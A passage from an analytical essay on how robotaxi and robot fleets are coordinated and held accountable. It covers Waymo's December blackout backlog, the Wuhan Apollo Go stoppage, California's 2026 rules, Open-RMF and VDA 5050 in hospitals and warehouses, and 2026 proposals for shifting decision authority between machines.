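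The table adds three variations. The half-minute waits are slightly optimistic, since requests arrive unevenly.

| Cars | Helpers | Driving time between requests | Average wait | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 60 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 8 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 500 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 5 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 91 |
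| 500 | 50 | 5 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 45 |

Doubling the fleet from 1,000 to 2,000 cars does not increase the number moving, and all the additional cars end up standing in the road. The helpers can release only 100 cars a minute, and each drives for five minutes, so at most 500 are ever moving. Taking half of the 1,000 cars out of service nearly eliminates the queue, which supports Koopman's view that Waymo should have suspended service sooner.

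The wait also appears suddenly, which the fan-out formula does not predict. With 1,000 cars and 50 helpers, there is hardly any queue as long as the cars drive for ten minutes or more between requests. Below about nine and a half minutes, each minute less of driving adds a minute of waiting. This may partly explain why Waymo noticed little trouble for five hours and then had a serious backlog, though dusk and heavier traffic could also have contributed.

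An obvious remedy is to hire more helpers. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, calls for the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. The example suggests why a company might not provide them unprompted. On an ordinary day, requests keep only about eight of the 50 helpers busy. The company would need nearly 100 to be ready for the blackout, and most of them would have nothing to do until the next one. Waymo's director of product management told the supervisors that the company can add assistance as demand rises, but its representatives could not say how many people it had added to handle surges.

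Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of requests instead. It now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need to send fewer of them. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, had argued in the Chronicle's report that the jams would have cleared if the cars had been free to proceed without this extra check. The 7,000 successful crossings support that view less than they appear to, because a person presumably had to approve some of them first.

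Each assistant used to judge one junction, so a mistake affected one car. Under the new arrangement, whoever marks a region as blacked out changes how every car in it behaves. This is probably better in a real blackout, but a wrong decision would affect hundreds of cars at once. Waymo would need a record of who marked the region and on what evidence.

### Advice that a car waits for

Shortly after the blackout, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered several explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars might have lost their wireless connection, or they might have rejected everything the assistants suggested. He also suspected that companies in this industry have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. Waymo's later account of a backlog fits the last explanation best.

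Smith was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require freeing one particular car first. If a helper gives the second car in a line permission to move while the first is still waiting, the second car remains stuck and may need permission again once the way is clear. Smith thinks this is hard to manage when a company treats each car "as independent rather than as part of a broader system". Koopman blames the company for lacking the capacity to help so many cars, and Smith adds that even a larger staff could use its time badly if nobody is looking at the jam as a whole.

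Waymo describes remote assistance as advice, which is also slightly misleading in this case. An assistant cannot force a car through a junction, but these cars would not cross until somebody answered. The answer therefore worked as permission, and in that sense the assistants had decision authority over these crossings. In other cases, a car may make a mistake by following advice it was free to reject. Markey's office cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

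The assistants also couldn't drive the stranded cars away remotely. Some of Waymo's American staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at two miles an hour, but Waymo told Markey in February that nobody had ever used this outside training, according to a Reuters report in Interaksyon. So on the night of the blackout, a car that couldn't continue by itself had to wait for someone to fetch it.

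The fire department also depended on Waymo for help, and the city's dispatchers rang the company's hotline for first responders 31 times. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo said the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers to the hotline. At the March hearing, Waymo's programme manager for incident response accepted "full responsibility for the communication gaps". That admission doesn't cover the decision to run hundreds of cars that could all need permission at the same time. In its January filing, the company had told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's rulemaking should address.

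### When a safe stop for one car is unsafe for a city

A minimal risk condition is the stable state that an automated vehicle enters when it cannot continue its trip. This state is often a stop, and it is meant to keep the risk of a crash low. SAE J3016, the standard that sorts driving automation into levels, defines the term. A level 4 car must reach this state without a person's help, whereas a level 3 car may rely on someone to take over.

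Smith has argued for four years that the definition needs "a floor", a minimum that a stop must meet before it counts. If a car pauses in an active traffic lane to wait for remote assistance, in a way a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the more accurate label. That label would be awkward for a company that sells driverless rides, because the car has no driver to take over.

A floor for each car would help, but it would not account for how many cars stop at once. Other drivers can go round a single taxi stopped at a junction with its hazard lights on, but fifty taxis stopped within a few streets may block an ambulance, even if each car's choice was defensible given the information it had. No single car's estimate of risk includes the patient in that ambulance. Someone has to estimate the risk for the whole fleet, and only the operator has the information to do this in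 real time.

This could mean limiting how many cars may stand in traffic in one district, and withdrawing cars before the fleet reaches that limit. It could also mean choosing in advance where cars can pull over. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had called for emergency planning that involves local officials and covers overwhelmed remote assistants, lost communications and blocked roads. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Many cars might then lose their connection and find their road blocked at the same time, and the fire department would need the streets even more.

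Several companies told Markey's office that their cars will often pull over if they cannot reach an assistant in time. As his report points out, this assumes that the car can pull over without guidance. It also assumes that the road has room to pull over.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

At about 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began to receive reports that Apollo Go taxis had stopped in the road. Some were on an elevated ring road without traffic lights. The Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* relays media reports of passengers who were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in a middle lane, with traffic passing on both sides.

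Officials released few details. The police said that a preliminary investigation pointed to a "system failure" or "system malfunction", depending on the translation, and that nobody was hurt. The figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic officer in a video published by the Shanghai outlet The Paper, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Baidu did not immediately comment.

Press reports went further than the police and said that the cars had lost contact with the company's remote computers, which would explain why so many stopped together. But "system failure" could equally describe a faulty software update or an error in each car's own programs. Apollo Go's service in Wuhan was suspended and only partly resumed in August, when still no cause had been published.

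Nobody can say whether the Wuhan stoppage was the same kind of failure as the one in San Francisco. Most of Waymo's cars in San Francisco could drive but were waiting for permission, and nearly all of them later moved off by themselves. In Wuhan, one passenger read on the car's screen that the driving system had malfunctioned and that staff should arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. The passenger pressed an SOS button, was told that staff were on their way, and eventually got out alone. Local media reported that other people were stuck in their cars for nearly two hours.

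A promise of five minutes is plausible when one car breaks down, but not when a hundred do. In another invented example, ten crews that each need 20 minutes per car, including the drive through the traffic jam, would take 200 minutes to clear a hundred cars. The message on the screen apparently didn't depend on how many other cars had stopped, the same fault that Smith saw in San Francisco. A passenger who knows that help is two hours away might sensibly ring the police at once.

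A draft Chinese standard would require automated vehicles to act safely without remote help. If the reports about the cloud are right, this would address the failure in Wuhan more directly than hiring more remote assistants, who can't help a car that has lost its connection. But the standard would need something like Smith's floor to define what counts as safe, because a car that stops in the middle lane of a ring road and one that continues to the next exit and parks have both acted without remote help. It would also have to deal with a hundred cars heading for the same exit, a problem that requirements for individual vehicles could easily miss.

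### California's rules of April 2026

Before 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could penalize a robotaxi company that caused trouble only by suspending or revoking its permit. In August 2023, cars run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, froze at junctions and got in the way of emergency crews. The DMV did not want to close the service and had no power to shrink it, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) presents the new rules partly as a response to that experience. The rules also implement Assembly Bill 1777, which the legislature passed in 2024 after complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials.

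The DMV can now restrict a fleet's size, area, hours, speed or operation in certain weather, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) and the Assembly's paper. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem. After a blackout like the one in December, for example, the DMV could let a company run only as many cars in San Francisco as it can show it is able to help at the same time. This power fits the backlog best, though the DMV would need figures on staffing and requests to set a sensible limit.

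Since 1 July 2026, police have also been able to send a company a "notice of AV noncompliance" when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. Previously an officer could cite only a human driver, so police in San Bruno who saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn had nobody to ticket. A DMV spokesman says in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) that the notice goes to the company because "the manufacturer is the entity responsible for correcting the behavior". This is a sound principle, and because it makes the company answer for the software, the remote assistant and the programmers, nobody has to argue about which of them was driving.

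The notice is weaker than a ticket. The officer leaves it in the car with the registration papers, and the company has 72 hours to pass it on to the DMV, or 24 if the officer thought the driving was dangerous. The police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV depends on the company to report its own offence. The notice also carries no fixed penalty. Jacobs reports in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis* that the DMV says it may restrict, suspend or revoke a permit if the company cannot fix the problem.

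The rules for emergencies address complaints like those from December. A company must staff a dedicated line for emergency officials and answer within 30 seconds, and whoever answers must have current information about the car's situation. Officials near a car must be able to use it to reach someone with that information just as quickly. Under these rules, the dispatcher who waited 53 minutes would have reached someone within 30 seconds. The limit covers only the answer, so she might still have had to wait for the car to move. A fire department official told the March hearing that even when firefighters get through, the remote staff sometimes cannot move the vehicle.

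Emergency geofencing is perhaps a bigger change, because it gives local officials some decision authority over the fleet. Since July, they can send a company an electronic message that closes an area to its cars, and within two minutes the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. At the March hearing, Waymo's representative had said he couldn't commit to building the city's "avoid the area" notices into the company's software. A city no longer has to rely on the company's voluntary cooperation or a phone call from the mayor to close an area.

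The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction to the fleet, not to the cars' departure. The California DMV says in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it changed its definition to match the law, under which a manufacturer "must issue direction to its fleet". Geofencing should work well around a single burning building with clear streets on every side. During a blackout across a third of the city, officials might have to close dozens of districts, and every car told to leave would have to cross more junctions without working traffic lights. If the cars still requested permission at each one, a large geofence could lengthen the queue of requests.

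### What the rules leave open

The rules do not limit how many cars one remote assistant may serve. CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* reports that state senator Dave Cortese introduced a bill, SB 1246, that would set limits. A fixed ratio would be easy to check, but the invented example suggests it would be a crude safeguard. One helper could easily serve twenty cars when each requested help once an hour, but twenty was far too many when each requested it every five minutes. A stress test might be more useful. The company would have to show how its staff and software would cope if most of the cars in a city requested help within ten minutes.

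The new reporting duties would also miss most of the stops in the December blackout. Companies must report every "vehicle immobilization", including how long it lasted, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars stopped together. However, a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, either on the spot or remotely. More than 96% of the December stops ended when the car drove on by itself, so they would not count, even if the car had first blocked a junction for half an hour. At most 63 of the 1,593 stops would qualify, and fewer if some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way. The CPUC's own measure covers stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo still claims the right to keep those figures confidential.

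It is also unclear whether anyone will routinely check the 30-second rule. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, urged the DMV to require monthly reports on how many emergency calls companies answer within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes. The reporting duties listed in the Assembly's paper do not include this. Even if they did, an average would be of limited use, because a company could answer every call promptly for eleven months and then miss most of them on the night they matter most.

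Apart from the geofences, cities have gained little authority. At the March hearing, San Francisco supervisor Bilal Mahmood said that the city could not regulate Waymo, and this is still broadly true. San Diego's public transport operator protested against Waymo's expansion into its area, citing the December blackout as evidence that the cars could block its buses and trolleys. In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), dated 14 August, staff approved the expansion and ruled the objection out of scope because the DMV is responsible for safe operation on the road. They had asked Waymo for more information about how it protects riders during major disruptions. Each agency acted within its powers, but a city worried about its ambulances has to raise the matter with the DMV, although neither state agency is responsible for ambulances.

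### How the DMV has used its powers since July

On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In one case, three Waymo taxis entered the same closed section of Route 101. In another, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV had already imposed a restriction after similar incidents in May, and Waymo had made corrections that evidently did not work.

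The DMV's freeway ban is a fleet limit of the kind that the April rules allow. If a human driver enters a construction zone, the state can punish only that driver, but cars that run the same software are likely to repeat each other's mistakes, so it makes sense to restrict all of them on the evidence of a few. The ban was also narrower than a suspended permit, since the taxis could continue on surface streets (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). Waymo also stopped its freeway service in other states, where the DMV has no authority.

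There seems to be no public count of the notices police have issued since July, so it is too early to say whether the notices change anything. Waymo's cars also disrupted traffic around San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks, three days after the emergency rules took effect. The freeway ban will last until Waymo has shown that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo has to produce the evidence, and the DMV will review it.

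## Robots from different makers in one building

Waymo and Baidu each ran their own robotaxis, and in many warehouses one company supplies and runs every robot. A hospital is more likely to buy a delivery robot from one maker, a floor cleaner from another and its lifts from a third, so it needs a common system to stop them blocking one another. Open-RMF, an open-source system that grew out of a project for Singapore's hospitals, does this, but it leaves many decisions about priority to whoever installs it.

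### Warehouses with a single owner

On 16 July 2021, three robots collided at a warehouse of the online grocer Ocado in Erith, south-east London, and a fire started. The fire brigade was called at 12:42 and had the fire under control by 02:17 the next morning. According to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021), the brigade sent 15 fire engines and around 100 firefighters, and about 800 staff had left the building before they arrived. CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service* reports that the site handled up to 150,000 orders a week. Ocado had to cancel thousands of orders.

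In its *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021), Ocado Group attributed the fire there to a collision between robots. It said that nobody was hurt and that the fire had damaged less than 1% of the grid on which the robots move. The cause given in Bateman's *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders* (2021) also came from the company.

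In its statement, Ocado didn't explain why the robots collided. One of them may have had a fault, or the software that directs them may have sent them to the same place. The difference hardly matters for deciding which company to hold accountable, because Ocado runs both the robots and the software. It can also change either one without asking a partner. The drawback is that the public's main source on the cause of the collision is Ocado, the company that has to answer for it.

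Amazon uses this arrangement on a much larger scale. In mid-2025 it deployed its millionth robot, at a warehouse in Japan, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). It had about 1.56 million employees at the time. Chain Store Age's *Amazon hits major robot milestone; launches new robotics AI model* reports that the robots work at more than 300 sites. Amazon has begun to direct their traffic with an AI system called DeepFleet, which improves travel efficiency by 10%, according to GeekWire.

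Fortune (2024) reported that Amazon's warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, was the company's first to combine eight different robot systems in one building. Combining them must cause plenty of engineering problems, but Amazon alone decides which robots go first, and no other company owns any of the robots that have to wait.

### How Open-RMF keeps robots apart

Open-RMF (Open Robotics Middleware Framework) connects robots, lifts and doors from different makers. Singapore's Ministry of Health and National Robotics Programme supported the project, and the Open Source Robotics Foundation (OSRF) publishes its manual. OSRF explains the need for Open-RMF by comparing robots with people. When a cleaner and a delivery person meet in a corridor, they glance at each other and one of them adjusts. Robots from a single maker can usually avoid each other too, but robots from different makers often have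 no way to communicate.

It might seem simpler to have one central computer steer every robot. But suppliers are often responsible for keeping their own computers running, and may see it as "an unacceptable liability" to share them with a competitor, according to OSRF's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each supplier therefore keeps its own control software, and a program called a fleet adapter connects it to Open-RMF. OSRF's *RMF Core Overview* describes how the fleets then avoid conflicts:

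1. Each fleet publishes the routes its robots intend to take, with times, to a shared schedule. It updates them after delays or changes, and other fleets can plan around them.
2. The schedule software looks ahead for conflicts. Each robot has a footprint, which is roughly the circle it occupies, and a larger vicinity that other robots should stay out of. A conflict occurs if one robot's footprint is due to enter another's vicinity.
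3. The software notifies the fleets involved, and they negotiate. Each fleet submits the routes it would prefer and then routes that accommodate the other fleets. If it can't accommodate a proposal, it rejects it and sends back alternatives, usually between 10 and 200 of them.
4. A program that OSRF calls a "third-party judge" chooses one set of routes and tells the fleets to follow it. The judge comes from the system integrator, the company that fits all the parts together in a particular building.

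With many robots on the move, a fleet's planner may fail to find any solution and withdraw from the negotiation. If negotiations keep failing, the robots may deadlock. OSRF considers success "practically assured" at that point, because robots that stand still no longer change the problem while the software tries to solve it. According to ROS Index, robots using Open-RMF's reservation system for destinations should never deadlock if each floor has at least as many parking spots as robots.

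The fleet adapter also handles doors. It signals the door to open, sends the robot through, and holds it on the far side until the door has closed. It locates the doors using a map that somebody has drawn of the building. The imagined carrier that blocked its own storeroom door would have needed a waiting point further back on that map.

### A medicine robot meets a linen robot

Suppose a hospital corridor is 20 metres long and too narrow for two robots to pass. A linen robot plans to enter from the east at 10:00:00, and a medicine robot from the west at 10:00:10. Both drive at half a metre per second, so each needs 40 seconds to get through. This speed comes from the sample settings in OSRF's *Fleet Adapter Tutorial (Python)*, which also give each robot a footprint radius of 0.3 metres and a vicinity radius of 0.5 metres.

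The robots conflict as soon as their centres are less than 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 metres apart. Once both are in the corridor, the distance between them at t seconds past ten is

20 − 0.5t − 0.5(t − 10) = 25 − t metres

This falls to 0.8 metres at t = 24.2, so the conflict begins just after 10:00:24. The schedule software can detect it minutes earlier, when both fleets have published their routes.

If the linen robot goes first, it leaves the corridor at 10:00:40 and the medicine robot enters 30 seconds late. If the medicine robot goes first, the linen robot waits until 10:00:50. The linen robot might also be able to use another corridor, which would add 20 seconds to its trip.

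| Outcome | Delay to linen | Delay to medicine | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linen robot goes first | 0 seconds | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Medicine robot goes first | 50 seconds | 0 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Linen robot takes the detour | 20 seconds | 0 seconds | 20 seconds |

By default, Open-RMF treats all robots as equal and chooses the plan with the smallest total delay. It would therefore choose the detour, but only if the linen fleet proposes it. If that fleet's adapter never proposes detours, the linen robot goes first and the medicine waits, even though nobody at the hospital decided that linen was more urgent. A supplier could gain from an adapter that doesn't propose detours, and no robot would report a fault.

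An integrator can replace the default judge. Suppose the new one multiplies each second of delay to medicine by five. Letting the linen robot go first then adds 5 × 30 = 150 points of delay, while letting the medicine robot go first adds 50, so the medicine robot goes first even without a detour. Any weight above 50/30, or about 1.7, has the same effect here. The choice between a weight of five and fifty would matter in other encounters, and a hospital manager is probably better placed than a programmer to make it.

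### Where the hospital's priorities enter

Open-RMF decides which robot gets a job before any robots meet. When a nurse requests a delivery, a program called the dispatcher announces it to all the fleets, and each fleet that can do the job replies with a bid that states its cost. According to OSRF's *Tasks in RMF*, the dispatcher can award the task to the robot that would finish soonest or to the bid with the lowest cost, among other rules. Suppose a busy robot could deliver at 10:06 by postponing another job, while an idle one could deliver at 10:08. The soonest-finish rule picks the busy robot, but the lowest-cost rule may pick the idle one if the postponed job counts as a cost.

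The dispatcher waits for a fixed period even if all the bids have arrived, which a user complains about in the forum thread *Why a strict bidding time window system vs a timeout system*. A long period delays every task, but a short one may not give a fleet with a long queue enough time to calculate its bid. If no bid arrives, the task fails. Achllle reports in *Idle robot doesn't submit bid (#16)* that this happened while a robot stood idle. In a hospital, somebody would have to notice the failed task and request it again.

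The hospital's priorities can therefore enter at several points, and different people write the rules at each.

| Rule | What it affects | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Priority of a request | How urgently a fleet treats the task | The staff member or hospital software that requests it |
| Cost function | What a fleet bids and the order of its jobs | Open-RMF's developers, unless someone replaces their default |
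| Rule for awarding tasks | Which fleet gets the job | The integrator, usually from the developers' options |
| Judge | Which robot gives way | Open-RMF's developers by default, or the integrator |
| Emergency mode | Whether an urgent robot can make others give way | The integrator |

Priority belongs to the task, and the default judge does not use it when robots meet. If a nurse marks a delivery as urgent, the dispatcher might assign it immediately, but the robot could still wait 30 seconds for the robot carrying linen. The nurse might reasonably expect her delivery to go first everywhere, since she would have no reason to suspect that the two programs use different rules.

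In an emergency, a fleet can force a new negotiation by deliberately publishing a route that conflicts with other fleets' routes. This works reliably only if the integrator has written a judge that always favours the urgent robot. The hospital also needs a rule about who may declare an emergency, because every supplier wants its own robots to arrive on time. All these rules are set before the robots start work, although two 2026 research proposals would let authority pass between machines while they run.

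### Fleets that Open-RMF can only pause or watch

The corridor example assumes that Open-RMF can choose the paths of both robots, which OSRF calls "full control". Some suppliers only let it pause and resume their robots. "Read only" fleets report where their robots are and where they are headed, but accept no commands. According to OSRF's *Read-only Fleet Integration*, this option is mainly for older systems whose designers didn't expect another company to command the robots.

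If the linen fleet is read-only, the medicine robot has to give way whatever the judge's weights are, because Open-RMF cannot make the linen robot wait. In effect, the least cooperative supplier gets the right of way. If both fleets are read-only, Open-RMF cannot make either robot give way, so OSRF allows at most one read-only fleet in any shared space. A fleet with no connection is incompatible with the system.

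Being able to pause a robot solves much of this problem. Open-RMF could hold the linen robot at the corridor entrance for 50 seconds. But if the two robots have already met inside, pausing one doesn't clear the corridor, and someone may have to move a robot by hand. According to a reply in *Feature and limitation of traffic-light adapter*, the adapter had a "very narrow" goal, to manage traffic for robots that can accept only pause and resume commands.

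Changi General Hospital in Singapore requires suppliers' fleets to share their robots' locations and goals and to accept commands to pause and resume. That is the minimum level of compliance. At the highest level, the hospital's system can also change the robots' goals and paths. A hospital has far more influence over a supplier before signing the contract, so that is a sensible time to secure the power to intervene.

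### The trial at Tampines Regional Library

The most detailed evidence on a working installation comes from a public library in Singapore, where robots cleaned floors and scanned bookshelves. In RMF@TRL's *RMF Systems Engineering Handbook* (2022), the project team notes that a single integrator used to install robots "end to end". Open-RMF splits that responsibility among building systems, traffic software and robot fleets, which the handbook presents as a problem.

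The team assigned a company to each part and one to the whole system. Hope Technik, an engineering firm, connected the lift and doors and was also the overall integrator. Senserbot, a robot company, worked on the fleets and shared work on the core software with OSRF's Singapore office. Each supplier tested its own component before the joint tests began.

The simulated tests found faults that a test of one robot would probably have missed. In one, four robots drove back and forth across the same junction overnight, and some runs ended in deadlock. The causes included bad task estimates from the fleets and adapter replies that reached the scheduler in the wrong order. The developers corrected the software until the robots could run all night without deadlock.

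The tests on site were 20 trips by lift and through doors, five trips to a charger and five fire alarms. The team wanted a success rate of 95%, but 30 runs are too few to establish this, even if all of them succeed. A system with a true success rate of 95% would complete all 30 about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21), and one with a rate of 90% would do so about 4% of the time. The tests in which two makers' robots shared a lift or a door were simulated. The trial is therefore better evidence that robots can use a building's lifts and doors than that competing makers' robots can share them.

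In a simulated fire alarm, a robot on its normal route drove to a safe parking place, but a robot scanning a shelf didn't do so until someone canceled its task. Relying on a person is a worrying weakness in a system meant to run without active monitoring, because that person would have to remember the robot during an evacuation.

The lift depended less on the robots' software. It received the alarm directly, went to the first floor and kept its doors open. Its controller then ignored all requests from robots until someone restarted it. Staff also had a key that returned the lift to ordinary use, so they could intervene quickly without understanding how the fleets negotiate.

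The team's preliminary cost estimate for a second installation, at Punggol Regional Library, was about $100,000, roughly 90% less than the first. This suggests that much of the integration work carries over to new buildings. A hospital that uses robots to deliver medicine could expect some extra costs for cybersecurity, which the library team didn't make a primary concern because a failure would only interrupt cleaning and shelf scanning.

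### VDA 5050, a common language for fleets

Factories often prefer a central fleet controller that sends orders to robots from several makers. The German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA) and the engineering association VDMA developed VDA 5050, a standard format for messages between the controller and the robots. In the first live test, in Dortmund in 2021, a controller from another company directed six vehicles from different makers, according to Power Progress' *VDA 5050 2.0.0 for AGVs is launched*.

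VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) defines the messages, of which orders, state reports and instant actions matter most here. An order gives the robot a route, as a series of points and the connections between them, and actions to perform on the way. The robot sends state reports on its progress and any errors. An instant action is a command to carry out immediately, such as cancelling the current order.

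The controller can release a route in stages. In the hospital corridor, it could release the medicine robot's route to the ward and the linen robot's route only as far as the entrance, then extend the linen robot's order at 10:00:50. A robot that loses its connection keeps its order and drives to the last released point, so if the linen robot lost its connection before the extension, it would stop safely at the entrance. If the controller had already released the corridor, the robot would drive through it while out of contact.

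The current version of VDA 5050 is 3.0.0, dated March 2026. It replaced version 2.1.0, which VDA (2024) announced in August 2024. The work took three years and 32 workshops, according to *VDA 5050 3.0.0 Is Here* (Kuehn, 2026), a post from a company that took part. The main change is better support for robots that plan their own paths. The controller can now define zones that are closed, one-way or open only with its permission (VDA, 2026). The robot plans a path that follows the zone rules and can share it with the controller. Version 3.0.0 also adds a power-saving mode and error messages in local languages.

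Zones let the robot make some decisions that the controller used to make. Under the older approach, whoever programmed the controller chose the exact path, so an investigator could start with them after a collision. With zones, she would also need to know why the robot chose its path and whether the controller had received that path in time to reject it.

### Who keeps the robots safe

VDA states that the document is not a safety standard. Orders, state reports and instant actions all use a "best effort" setting that doesn't guarantee delivery. A stop command might never reach the robot, so an operator shouldn't rely on it to protect a person in the robot's way.

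The main safety duties fall to four parties, through safety standards, contracts and ordinary engineering practice:

- The vehicle's maker has to build in protection that works without the network, such as detecting people, braking and an emergency stop. ISO 3691-4, the international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, covers these functions.
- The controller's supplier has to ensure that its software doesn't send robots into one another's way. VDA lists the detection and resolution of deadlocks and communication errors among the controller's functions.
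- The integrator has to assess the risks of the combined system and test it. At Tampines, the overall integrator and the government's technology agency were in charge of the hazard analysis, including fire safety.
- The site operator has to supply correct information about routes, doors and robots, and keep the building as the risk assessment assumed. ISO 3691-4 also contains requirements for the areas where trucks operate.

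VDA 5050 doesn't allocate responsibilities among these parties, and VDA and VDMA exclude their own liability for its use. The vehicle standards also may not suit a public building. The Tampines team wanted to identify requirements for an operational standard for indoor systems like Open-RMF, to complement ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots.

### Who answers for the combined behaviour

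A critic could object that a shared interface standardises the messages without establishing who is accountable for what the robots do together. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), which leads the technical work on VDA 5050, replies briefly in *What is the VDA 5050?* that the standard is a communication interface and that the robots have to comply with local safety standards.

This reply is fair but incomplete. A message format for thousands of sites can't contain the right priorities for each of them, and common error reports make it easier to investigate robots from different makers. But it covers each robot separately, and robots that all meet their safety standards can still deadlock. VDA 5050 makes the controller responsible for resolving such a deadlock but doesn't specify the method or the rules of priority. A buyer therefore can't judge from the VDA 5050 label how well a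 controller will handle a crowded corridor.

The integrator is the most natural candidate to answer for the whole system, at least technically, because it draws the traffic map, connects the fleets and can choose the judge. It may also decide how robots respond to a broken lift. In the thread *How to inform RMF that lift or door are not available?*, Open-RMF's lead developer leaves it to the integrator to decide when to close a lane, saying the integrator will "know best" what suits the building.

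However, an integrator may leave once the system works, and a building may have several integrators. ROSCon's *The State of Open RMF* notes that different integrators might install and maintain the various fleets. If a supplier changes its adapter six months later, the earlier overnight test results may no longer be reliable. Whatever duties European law places on the integrator, the hospital's contract should specify who repeats the tests after an update and who may change the judge's weights.

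The contract should also specify who keeps the records. The shared schedule contains the robots' intended routes, which may differ from the routes they took. Open-RMF's *RMF Demos* states that the Open-RMF web server uses a non-persistent database by default, so the integrator has to set up permanent storage. Without it, if a routine update made the medicine robot start giving way to the linen robot, the hospital might have no earlier records to compare.

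## Two 2026 proposals for deciding which machine has authority

Under Open-RMF and VDA 5050, people decide before the robots start which program will settle a dispute. This works badly when that program has the wrong information. If a controller's map shows a blocked corridor as clear, the controller will keep sending robots there, and a robot that detects the obstruction may not be allowed to change the plan. Two research proposals from 2026 address this in nearly opposite ways. Markaj, Jobs and Gehlhoff would move decision authority to whichever machine currently has the better information. Xue Qin and four co-authors would leave each robot in charge of its own actions and let other robots request its help. The evidence for both comes mainly from simulations.

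### Authority that follows information

A world model is a machine's or control system's current picture of its surroundings. In July 2026, Markaj, Jobs and Gehlhoff published their World-Model-Aware Responsibility Framework for logistics sites, where autonomous vehicles work next to less automated machinery under a central control system. The central system's model covers the whole site but may be out of date in parts, while a vehicle's model covers only what is nearby but is often more current. Designers normally fix in advance whether the central system or the vehicle decides, but the framework lets authority move between them.

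It places each situation on two axes. One is how observable the equipment is, which depends largely on how automated it is. An autonomous vehicle can report its position constantly, while an old conveyor may report nothing. The other axis is the quality of the central model, meaning how fresh it is and whether its parts agree with one another. Together the axes produce four zones. If authority goes to the party with the better model, the consequences are roughly these:

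| | Central model fresh and consistent | Central model stale or inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment easy to observe | The central system can decide, because it knows the state of the site and of the machine | The machine should decide, if it is automated enough to act on what it detects |
| Equipment hard to observe | The central system can decide about the site, but has to guess what this machine is doing | Nobody has a reliable picture, so stopping or asking a person seems safest |

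A handoff can happen when the central model's quality falls below a threshold, or when a vehicle gets close enough to something to check it directly. An invented example shows how distance and freshness interact. Suppose a transfer point, where vehicles pick up or drop off goods, switches between ready and not ready at random moments, on average once every ten minutes. The chance that a record t minutes old is still right is then

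½(1 + e^(−t/5))

The central record's chance of being correct starts at 100% and falls over time towards 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin. If a vehicle's sensors can correctly judge from across the hall whether the transfer point is occupied 60% of the time, the central record remains more reliable for about eight minutes. Right beside the point, where the sensors are correct 95% of the time, the record remains more reliable for only 32 seconds. A site could calculate its thresholds this way, but it would first have to measure how often occupancy changes and how well each vehicle detects it. It would also have to consider the consequences of each error, since driving into an occupied transfer point may be much worse than waiting outside an empty one.

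Recent information can still be wrong. In the hospital, the inspector's camera had only just mistaken a wet floor for an obstacle, so a rule that favours recent observations from nearby would have accepted its report. The vehicle with the best view may also lack the most important information. It can detect that the transfer point is occupied without having any information that the load behind it contains urgent medicine.

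If the machines belong to different companies, the framework also gives suppliers an incentive to withhold data. A supplier that shares little data makes the central model worse, which strengthens the case for letting the supplier's own robot decide. Read-only fleets gain the right of way under Open-RMF for a similar reason. A hospital that used the framework would therefore need to set a minimum for data sharing in its contracts.

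### Deadlock as a failure of authority

Engineers usually explain a deadlock in terms of resources, such as the patch of floor that the carrier and the door robot both need, but they often look for deadlocks late. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), the general methods for planning logistics sites leave deadlocks out, so engineers may only discover them when testing the control rules in a simulation.

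Markaj, Jobs and Gehlhoff argue that some deadlocks have a different cause, which managing resources neither explains nor prevents. They sort deadlocks by the state of authority at the time:

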